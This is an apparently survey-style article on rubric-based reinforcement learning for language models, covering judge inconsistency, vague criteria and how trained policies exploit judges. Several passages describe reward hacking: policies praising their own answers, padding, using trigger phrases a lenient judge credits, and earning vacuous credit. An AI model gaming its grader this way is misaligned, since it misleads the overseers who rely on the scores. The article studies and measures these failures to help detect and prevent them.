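For comparison, Rezaei and colleagues trained another copy of the model in the same study on a judge's overall score, with no rubric. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose to 42.2%, while its length-controlled win rate fell to 26.9%. Since the same pattern appeared without a rubric, missing criteria can't be the only reason trained models write longer answers. Judge models' tendency to score long answers higher probably contributes.

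Some policies also learn to praise their own answers. According to Rezaei and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that answers began to include remarks such as "The following advice is the most relevant" during rubric training, and that these remarks often led the judge to mark the answer as relevant. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one policy increasingly wrote that its answer satisfied the rubric as training went on, even when the answer lacked the derivation or explanation that the prompt requested. By step 600, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric score could not separate good answers from bad ones in those groups.

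Self-praise raises the reward when the judge accepts an answer's claims about itself as evidence and no criterion penalises them. A developer could fix either problem. *OPD Before RL* tests the first by regrading suspicious answers with a judge that must quote supporting text and may not give credit for the claim alone.

### Runs with more encouraging results

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 321 instruction-following prompts with expert-written criteria. The average answer shrank from 1,158 tokens in the first pass through the data to 782 in the third, then grew to 1,452 in the fifth. They found no linear trend in length over the whole run. At the best checkpoint, halfway through, the rubric score on separate validation prompts had risen from 0.756 to 0.795, and the answers were a third shorter than at the start.

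The largest gains were on criteria for style, phrasing and format. Extra text seldom helps an answer meet these criteria, which may be why the policy didn't write longer answers. After the best checkpoint, the validation score fell to 0.629. This looks more like training breaking down than like reward hacking, which would have kept the rubric score high. The evidence is limited because Rao and Callison-Burch made a single run of 50 steps and chose the best checkpoint using the same prompts on which they report the gain. They also caution that a stable length doesn't rule out other flaws in the reward.

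Abilities that no criterion tests directly can improve too. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions and rubrics that a model had written from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge could see the source passage and check facts against it, but the policy couldn't. The average rubric reward on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. The model also improved on four tests that have answer keys and have nothing to do with the rubrics:

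| Test | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (graduate science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (a harder subset) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

A judge's preferences can't explain these gains, which are consistent with the covariance calculation. But the untrained model scored at about chance on GPQA's four-option questions, so part of its improvement may come from learning to give answers in the expected form. On GPQA Diamond, the trained model answered 16 more of the 198 questions correctly.

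Bhattarai and colleagues made only one training run and didn't run these four tests on a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents, so the gains may come more from the scientific material than from the rubric reward. Tests scored only on the final answer would also miss the padding and false asides that Mahmoud and colleagues observed.

### Are the missing criteria the cause?

Mahmoud and colleagues call their own evidence correlational. They compare answers to the same prompt at different stages of one run, and two quantities that both rise during training will correlate in such data even if neither affects the other. The covariance calculation instead compares many answers to one prompt from the same checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also had the computing budget for only one run per setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary with a different random seed.

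*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides more direct evidence of cause by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the rubric reward changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

- Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.
- Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test changed it by 0.3, because no criterion forbade the test.
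- Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9.

The second edit shows that a policy could add a serious but unmentioned fault without lowering its score. The third points to a different problem, because removing the most important advice lowered the score so little. Even a complete list of criteria would not help much if the weights let minor points make up for a major one.

If omission were the main problem, adding the missing criteria should largely solve it. Ryu and colleagues tried this in medicine by adding two criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. In a separate run, they gave more weight to the fault criteria already in the rubrics. They also tested a reward that combined the rubric score with the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct.

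| Training reward | Win rate against untrained model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two added criteria | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Heavier fault criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Rubric and share of good sentences | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Measuring the qualities sentence by sentence had a much larger effect than adding criteria that named them, which made almost no difference. One likely reason is that the added criteria were all-or-nothing. A long answer from a small model will nearly always contain some unnecessary or false sentence, and a criterion that every sampled answer fails has no effect on a GRPO update. A score based on the share of good sentences rises whenever the policy drops or corrects a single bad one. The added criteria were also heavily outnumbered, since RubricHub rubrics average about 26 criteria.

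How the verdicts are combined also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit for a group of related criteria only if an answer met all of them. Training then lowered the score on the physician-consensus criteria from 54.1 to 34.9, compared with 26.0 under the usual sum. Halving the maximum answer length instead raised the final score only to 27.1. Adding up separate verdicts therefore seems to account for about a third of the loss, and missing criteria could explain some of the rest.

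A direct test would remove criteria instead of adding them. Researchers could start with rubrics that cover accuracy through several specific, checkable criteria, and train three sets of models:

- one on the full rubrics;
- one on the rubrics without the accuracy criteria;
- one on the rubrics without an equal weight of unrelated criteria, to allow for the effect of simply having a shorter list.

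Everything else would stay the same, and each set would use several seeds. Human experts who hadn't seen the rubrics would count the true and false claims in each answer. If accuracy fell further in the second set than in the other two, the missing criteria would be the cause. Counting both kinds of claim would show whether the models had become less reliable or were only producing more claims.

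## Why do judges score vague criteria inconsistently?

If a rubric names a quality without defining it, judges have to decide what it means. They may then disagree about, for example, whether answer A "is clear" when its advice is sound but densely technical. Or they may all agree on a meaning that the rubric's author didn't intend, which is harder to notice.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) separates two ways a term can be unclear. An *ambiguous* term has several meanings. For example, "harmful" could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A *vague* term in the strict sense has one meaning but no sharp boundary, such as "tall", because no particular height makes a person tall. A criterion is vague in a broader sense if it leaves open which answers meet it, and such a criterion can have either problem or both.

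"Is clear" is both ambiguous and vague. It could mean that a patient can follow the answer, or that the answer gives definite advice. Answer A fails on the first meaning and passes on the second. The author can remove this ambiguity by writing "a patient with no medical training can follow it". Answer C, the single plain sentence, then obviously passes, and an answer full of unexplained pharmacology obviously fails. But an answer with two technical terms, one of which the patient could guess, is still borderline. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, defining a term deals with its ambiguity but not always with its vagueness.

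An ambiguous criterion can make judges disagree about a whole class of answers, such as every answer that is definite but technical, whereas a vague criterion should make them disagree mainly about borderline answers.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

A judge can score the same answer differently the second time, and two judges can disagree about one answer. A single judge can also give different verdicts to two answers that deserve the same one, for example by failing a short answer for its jargon and passing a longer one with just as much.

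Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give a formula that separates a judge's own indecision from differences between judges. They devised it for people interpreting policies, but it works equally well for judges applying a criterion. Let x be the probability that a particular judge passes the answer, and m the average of x over all the judges. The conflict score is 4m(1 − m), which is 0 when every verdict would be the same and 1 when the pooled verdict is a coin flip. It splits exactly into two parts:

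4m(1 − m) = average of 4x(1 − x) + 4 × variance of x

The first part comes from indecision within each judge, and the second from differences between judges. Here are three imaginary pairs of judges scoring answer A on "is clear":

| Each judge's chance of passing A | Conflict score | From indecision | From differences between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
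| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The top two pairs have the same score but need different remedies. Averaging many verdicts from one judge would make the reward more stable if both judges' verdicts vary between runs, but it would change nothing if each judge always gives the same verdict and the two disagree. The formula also scores one answer at a time, so it can't detect a judge that treats similar answers differently.

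### A judge can repeat itself and still misread the criterion

Modern judges can be very consistent when they score the same answer again. Yazdani and colleagues collected three separate yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-5.5 on each combination of prompt, answer and criterion, using four datasets and answers from three policies. All three verdicts matched in 96.19% of cases. Each remaining case had one dissenting verdict, so 1.27% of all verdicts differed from the majority.

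The average includes many easy verdicts. In a smaller sample from three of the datasets, two verdicts on the same answer agreed 94.9% of the time overall, but only 88.9% of the time on uncertain criteria. Yazdani and colleagues define these as criteria that between 10% and 90% of a policy's answers met. An uncertain criterion isn't necessarily vague, since a policy may meet a precise requirement only half the time. But uncertain criteria matter more in training, because they are more likely to get different verdicts for different answers in a GRPO group. Depending on the dataset and policy, 52% to 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in the group.

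Small inconsistencies also add up across a rubric. Many answers to a prompt earn similar totals, so one or two changed verdicts can reverse their order. With the usual weighted sum, only 70.6% of answer pairs with different rewards kept their order when the judge scored them again.

Repeatability also depends on the judge and its settings. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges rate news summaries from 1 to 5 and rate a sample of them three times. Run-to-run disagreement was close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna. Haiku's scores were bound to repeat because it ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's choice of words.

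High repeatability shows that a judge applies the criterion in a stable way, but not that it applies it as intended. A judge that takes "is clear" to mean "commits to definite advice" could pass answer A a thousand times in a row, and so could a judge that ignored the answer and always passed it.

### Disagreement between judges

Different judges agree much less often than one judge agrees with itself. Rao and Callison-Burch compared 2,793 pairs of verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on reports by three AI research systems, and found that the two judges agreed 78.5% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance. For example, two judges that each pass nine answers in ten at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.53 overall, and ranged from 0.65 for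 the weakest system to 0.40 for the top-ranked one.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports relatively high agreement on signs visible in the text, such as whether a model refused a request, and lower agreement on qualities that depend on context.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, traced many disagreements between judges to one ambiguous word, "relevant". Six judges assessed 624 citations in a long report that contained deliberate errors, deciding separately whether each source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim. They disagreed on relevance for 263 citations (42%) and on support for 115 (18%). The relevance disputes most often involved a source that was on topic but factually wrong. The criterion didn't specify whether such a source counts as relevant,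 so each judge had to choose. Adding a sentence that limits relevance to topic would remove that ambiguity. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) differed less between the two criteria, averaging 0.62 for relevance and 0.67 for support.

Broader principles leave more room for interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of judge models to apply written rules to 5,000 scenarios based on real chatbot conversations. They note that a model could read "minimize harm" as covering only physical harm, or as also covering emotional and reputational harm, and could switch unpredictably between the two. The judges disagreed less after the researchers refined ambiguous rules or told the judges which method of interpretation to use.

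Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that such convergence can hide the problem. They report that 85% of scenarios in the same experiment led to disagreement about what benefits humanity. They take this as a sign that several readings are reasonable, so getting every model to choose the same one would create a false consensus. The objection is weaker when a rubric's author had a definite meaning in mind, though even then judges can agree with one another and still miss that meaning.

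In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges came closest to human raters when a rubric pointed to something visible in the text. When the rubric's meaning depended on the raters' own conventions, such as comparing an essay with those of other English learners, all the language-model judges erred in the same direction. Possible causes include literal reading of the rubric, shared training and a tendency to avoid top marks, but the data can't separate them.

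### Does the verdict depend on the answer?

A judge should change its verdict when the answer changes in a way that matters, and only then. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well a judge's verdicts can be predicted without the answer. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge four models' answers on HealthBench, then trained a small classifier to predict its verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails, was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing would score 0.50.

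A perfect judge could also produce this result, so it doesn't prove that the wording biases the judge. "Gives the correct starting dose" is harder to meet than "recommends seeing a doctor", so a classifier could predict more failures on the first without reading any answers. Yazdani and colleagues use this link between wording and difficulty in their reward method. Their network predicts a criterion's difficulty from the prompt and the criterion text, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.38 to 0.48 with actual failure rates. Bagaria and colleagues also found that words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet. Many HealthBench criteria describe faults, and most answers may avoid those faults and so leave the criteria unmet.

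Bagaria and colleagues recognise that difficulty could explain the classifier's success, so they also ran two tests, one reversing the answer and the other reversing the criterion. For the first, another model wrote one answer to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it. The judge told them apart correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44.4%, and got them the wrong way round in 17.8%. The researchers checked the answers by hand, but some may not have been as different as intended.

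The second test reversed the meaning of the criterion and left the answer unchanged. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. These figures are harder to interpret because an unchanged verdict can be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both "recommends antibiotics" and "advises against antibiotics". In most of the cases, the judge did mark both versions as unmet.

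The reversal tests are better evidence of a poor judge than the classifier is, but neither isolates the effect of vague wording. They also use a 7-billion-parameter judge, much weaker than GPT-5.5. A test of wording would keep the answer and the criterion's meaning fixed and change only the phrasing. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) comes close by testing reworded and reordered rubrics. Scores tended to shift more with methods that relied directly on the rubric text than with methods that adjusted the scores afterwards. Such tests also need repeat verdicts on the original wording, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, as *JudgeSense* (2026) notes.

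### Reliability differs from criterion to criterion

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, estimated reliability separately for each criterion. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it infers a student's ability from answers to several questions. Here each text takes the place of a student, and the questions are four versions of the judging prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. The model estimates a hidden quality for each text, with some uncertainty, and then

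reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty)

By convention, 0.7 or more is acceptable. The table shows the range across seven judges for some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Texts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | News summaries (SummEval) | 0.84–0.94 |
| Coherence | Dialogue (TopicalChat) | 0.79–0.86 |
| Coherence | Assistant answers (HelpSteer-2) | 0.40–0.68 |
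| Groundedness | Dialogue (TopicalChat) | 0.70–0.73 |
| Understandability | Dialogue (TopicalChat) | 0.34–0.53 |

Almost every judge scored understandability, the criterion most like "is clear", less reliably than any other criterion. Its yes-or-no scale carries little information, but groundedness had the same kind of scale and was scored more reliably on the same dialogues. The wording of the criterion is one possible reason for the difference.

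The texts being scored can also make scores less reliable. If nearly every reply is understandable, the replies differ little in quality, and reliability will be low however well the author words the criterion. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that reliability figures depend partly on which answers a judge happened to score. The coherence rows fit this warning, since reliability was much lower on HelpSteer-2 than on SummEval even though both use five-point scales. But the two benchmarks also use different prompts to define coherence, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the texts.

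Choi and colleagues also changed the instructions. More detailed instructions generally made scores steadier when the prompt contained typing errors or synonyms, but did little to improve the reliability of understandability scores, which ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. When the judges also had to reason step by step, this reliability was higher than in the original test for all seven judges, but still no more than 0.67.

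### Physicians disagree too

Human experts provide a baseline for how much agreement to expect. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether answers met 34 consensus criteria. Each case was one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation, and nearly all cases had exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

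The criterion being applied explained 15.8% of the variance in the physicians' verdicts. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, which is also why a classifier can predict verdicts from a criterion's text. But the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether the physicians disagreed. Differences in leniency between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. Most of the variation came from particular cases, and physicians split mainly over answers of middling quality. Either vague boundaries or random error would produce that pattern.

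The criterion explains only a small share of the variance in disagreement, but when the outcome is yes or no, a small share can hide large differences between criteria. Suppose physicians disagreed on 15% of cases for half the criteria and 30% for the other half. The average would be 22.5%, as in the data, and half the criteria would cause twice as many disputes as the other half. Yet the criterion would explain only about 3% of the variance, because most of the rest comes from the unpredictability of any single case. The small share therefore doesn't rule out reducing disagreement with sharper wording, although Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not remove the limit on agreement.

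The comparison also includes only wordings already in use. If all 34 criteria were equally vague, the choice of criterion would explain none of the disagreement, even if vague wording caused all of it. The data do rule out the possibility that a few badly worded criteria cause most of the disputes. When Borgohain and Mariathas grouped the criteria by topic, the dispute rate ranged only from 19% to 30%. Bringing every group down to the lowest rate would reduce the overall dispute rate by about three percentage points. A larger reduction would require wording better than any in the set, or a change to something other than wording.

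They found a modest link between evaluative wording and disagreement. Three models classified each criterion by whether it called for an evaluation, a fact or a procedure. When evaluative language increased by one standard deviation, the dispute rate went with it from 22.5% to about 26%. Evaluative language explained about 1% of the variance. The estimate is uncertain because the models agreed only moderately on which language was evaluative.

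Missing information in the conversation had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had labelled conversations that lacked context or contained ambiguous phrasing. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of those cases, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference (13.4%). The ambiguous phrasing is in what the patient wrote, not in the criterion, so rewriting the criterion might not help. For example, if a patient asks about ibuprofen without saying which blood pressure tablets they take, physicians may disagree about whether the answer is safe.

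### Does sharper wording help?

Han and Kim tested this by rewriting criteria and measuring what changed. They split existing scoring guidelines into separate clauses and had five judges from three companies apply each one to sample texts. They then gave an editing model the disputed texts and the judges' explanations, and had it rewrite the clauses that caused the most disagreement. As a control, the model rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

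| Texts | Change in agreement between judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Dialogue (USR) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

The first column uses Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The second uses a different measure for each set of texts, so its rows aren't comparable. Only the increase on news summaries met the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. Rewriting the control clauses produced little of that gain, so it mattered which clauses the editor rewrote. But the judges came no closer to the expert ratings, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 became less consistent from one run to the next.

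The editor had no human ratings and couldn't ask the people who wrote the guidelines what they meant. When judges split over a clause, it could make them agree by choosing either reading, including the wrong one. For example, rewriting "is clear" as "uses complete, grammatical sentences" would probably bring the judges together, but they would then pass answer A despite its jargon. The experiment therefore shows the limits of clarifying a rubric from the judges' disagreements alone. An author who knows the rubric's purpose, or who checks the new wording against human verdicts, might do better.

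## What does a policy learn from a criterion the judge applies loosely?

If a judge makes random mistakes about a criterion, training mostly just slows down, but if it is reliably lenient towards one kind of answer, the policy learns to write that kind of answer. The judge's error rate at the start of training can be the same in both cases, so a developer who checks only that rate can't tell which outcome to expect.

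### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the judge gets each verdict on "is clear" wrong with probability e. A clear answer then passes with probability 1 − e and an unclear one with probability e, so the difference between their expected scores shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. At e = 0.1, a two-point criterion has the same average effect as an error-free one worth 1.6 points. If every criterion in a rubric has the same error rate, an answer that deserves a reward of R gets e + (1 − 2e)R on average, which keeps the answers in the same order. Individual answers still get wrong rewards, but these errors tend to cancel out over many prompts. The signal disappears only at e = 0.5 and reverses above that.

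Systematic errors don't cancel out. Suppose two hypothetical judges apply "is clear" as the only criterion. The first makes random errors on 10% of answers. The second is right except that it passes any answer that opens with "In simple terms", however dense the rest is. The table uses the exponential tilt from the covariance calculation to show the effect of strong training pressure.

| Kind of answer | Starting share | Average reward, random errors | Final share | Reward, lenient judge | Final share |
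|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 80% | 0.1 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Dense, opens with "In simple terms" | 10% | 0.1 | 0% | 1 | 50% |
| Plain | 10% | 0.9 | 100% | 1 | 50% |

Each judge misjudges 10% of the starting policy's answers. After training, the first still misjudges 10%, but the second misjudges 50%. The second judge hasn't changed, but the policy now writes more of the answers that this judge gets wrong.

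Gupta and Joshi (2026) found the same contrast in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, mostly on mathematical tasks. One model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. But another model's training collapsed with 30% reversed. In a controlled arithmetic task, training with a checker that passed any answer containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

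*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise concludes that a checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to the harm from systematic errors, though its experiments did not include rubric rewards. Encouraging results about random errors don't apply to systematic ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training models to write code with randomly flipped verdicts, and notes that such flips do not model a checker's persistent blind spots.

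Vague wording can cause either kind of error, but strong judges usually repeat their verdicts, so a stable misreading is the greater concern.

### How often is new credit undeserved?

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how a judge's errors grow during training. They also compared candidate judges with the panel of three frontier models on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, which shows whether the judges err more by passing criteria or by failing them. A wrong pass is a criterion that the candidate passed and the panel failed. Both figures are shares of all verdicts.

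| Candidate judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrong passes | Agreement, science | Wrong passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 84.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

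All seven judges were more likely to pass a criterion wrongly than to fail one wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. The two differed less when compared with human experts' verdicts on a separate set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1.

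Their main measure, the *exploitation rate*, is the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejects. They calculated it in four steps.

1. Every 25 training steps, the current policy answers the same 300 test prompts.
2. The training judge marks the answers. A criterion is *newly credited* if it passes now but failed at the previous checkpoint.
3. The panel marks the same answers. A new credit is *incorrect* if all three panel models reject it.
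4. The exploitation rate is the total weight of the incorrect new credits divided by the total weight of all new credits.

For example, suppose an answer about ibuprofen newly earns credit for the blood pressure warning (5 points) and for being clear (2 points), and the panel unanimously rejects the credit for clarity. The exploitation rate for that answer is 2 of the 7 new points, or 29%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
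|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge medical run, the panel judged nearly two-thirds of the policy's newly earned credit to be undeserved. Larger policies, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

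The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than its rise. A judge with random errors would also produce some incorrect new credits, because it would sometimes pass a criterion it had correctly failed 25 steps earlier. The rate could also rise without exploitation if the policy stopped improving, because fewer of its new credits would then be correct.

The rewards are better evidence. In the weak-judge medical run, the reward from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then drifted down to 0.36, while the training judge's reward kept rising. Random errors at a fixed rate can't cause this divergence. With error rate e and deserved reward R, the average training reward is e + (1 − 2e)R, which rises only if R does. The judge's errors must have depended on something in the answers that was becoming more common.

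HealthBench scores differed between the judges in a similar way. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The two runs were almost level at step 50, so a short trial would not have revealed the difference between the judges.

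### Knowing when to stop

A developer would have wanted to stop the weak-judge run around step 200 or 250, but could not have told this from the training reward, which peaked at or next to the final checkpoint in all four runs. The panel did show when progress ended, but it requires three frontier-model verdicts on every criterion at every checkpoint.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge. It compares the policy with itself under two conditions: when it can see the rubric, and when it sees only the prompt, as in training. The policy writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each of those answers with and without the rubric:

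gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative, because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote the answers. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write similar answers without the rubric.

The comparison is useful because the policy follows a rubric much better when the rubric is in its prompt. In the weak-judge medical run, answers written with the rubric in view earned panel rewards of 0.75 to 0.83 throughout training. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 this way, about twice the policy's highest reward without the rubric. The gap therefore measures progress towards a good and fairly steady target.

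Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the weak-judge medical setting, across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak. The gap was the better signal for when to stop, but either choice lost little panel reward.

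Longer answers don't explain these results. Answers grew more with the weak judge (4.1 times in medicine) than with the strong one (2.8 times), yet the gap stalled only with the weak judge.

The gap also can't reveal a missing criterion, because it measures only how closely the policy follows the existing rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept narrowing to the end, even though judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model.

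### What the judge gets wrong

To find out why the training judges gave undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four runs. GPT-5.4 read both sides' explanations and summarised each error in a sentence. A smaller model sorted the errors into three types. The examples below apply their definitions to the ibuprofen question.

| Type of error | Share | Example criterion | Answer that wrongly passes |
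|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Names a safer painkiller and gives its dose" | Names paracetamol but gives no dose |
| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | "Explains why the patient should ask a pharmacist" | Advises asking a pharmacist but gives no reason |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | "Says ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" | Says ibuprofen "can affect the heart" |

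GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from general limits of judging by rubric rather than from weaknesses specific to one model.

Better wording would probably help most with compound criteria, but a stricter instruction to the judge may not be enough, because the grading prompt already told judges to fail a criterion unless the answer met every part of it. Splitting a two-part criterion into two separate criteria would prevent the judge from overlooking half of it, but would also change the reward. If a four-point criterion became two criteria worth two points each, an answer that met only one part would earn two points instead of the zero a strict judge would have given before. The prompt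 also makes an exception for lists that follow "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item is enough, so an author who wants every item would need to avoid those words.

When a judge credits content that the answer doesn't state, rewording the criterion sometimes helps. A judge is more likely to infer that an answer "considers the risk to the kidneys" than that it "states that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys". But "explains why" and the blood pressure criterion in the last row are already explicit, so errors on such criteria call for a better judge.

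The way Mahmoud and colleagues selected the cases also suggests that the errors came from the judge rather than the wording of the criteria. They counted an error only if all three panel models rejected the credit, so the three models had agreed on what the criterion required. Wording can still matter, because a careless judge may apply a simple criterion more accurately than a complicated one. They did not test this by rewriting the criteria and counting the errors again.

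### Credit for content that isn't there

A judge sometimes gives credit to an answer that contains nothing the criterion asks for. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this *vacuous credit* in *MetaRubric*. In their example, a patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to attend check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

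Fan and Yoon tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the required content. They had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each of 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion in training. The first copy kept the generic statements but lacked everything that met the criterion, and the second was the reverse. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
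|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the content that should have decided the verdict lowered the pass rate for GPT-4o-mini by only 11 percentage points more than deleting filler did. The newer judge was more sensitive, but it still passed more than two-thirds of the answers that no longer met the criterion.

These percentages probably overstate how often a judge ignores what it reads. All the answers had earned credit in training, but some presumably earned it without containing the required content. Those answers had nothing to delete, so an unchanged verdict on them is not new evidence that the judge ignores content. The test also assumes that GPT-5.5 removed everything relevant.

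When a judge wrongly credits one answer, the advantage of every answer in the group can change. In the original ibuprofen rubric, answer D, which rambles about painkillers in general, earned 0.3 and had an advantage of −1.41. Suppose the judge wrongly credits D with the blood pressure warning. Its reward rises to 0.8, and the advantages of answers A to D become +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 and +0.58. Training now reinforces D as strongly as A, which gave the warning. Answer C, the single plain sentence, drops from −0.47 to −1.73 even though the judge's verdicts on it are unchanged.

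Fan and Yoon blame both the judge and the wording. They argue that a criterion that reads "considers the patient's location" will keep rewarding answers that merely mention regional differences, whatever its weight, whereas "asks for the patient's location" would not. They revise such wording during training and have the judge score separately whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, with the lowest score capping the credit. In an experiment with one training run per setting, removing these evidence checks lowered a 4-billion-parameter policy's accuracy score on the hardest HealthBench conversations by 1.22 points.

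### How quickly does a policy find a weakness?

Real judges have many overlapping biases, which makes it hard to say when a policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a known bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric as usual. A second judge adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a particular feature in the answer. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the total rises but the rubric score does not.

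They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The planted features were particular words, a fixed three-part structure, blessing phrases and praise of the answer itself. They dated the start of exploitation to the step when both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had crossed their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

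| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | step 68 |
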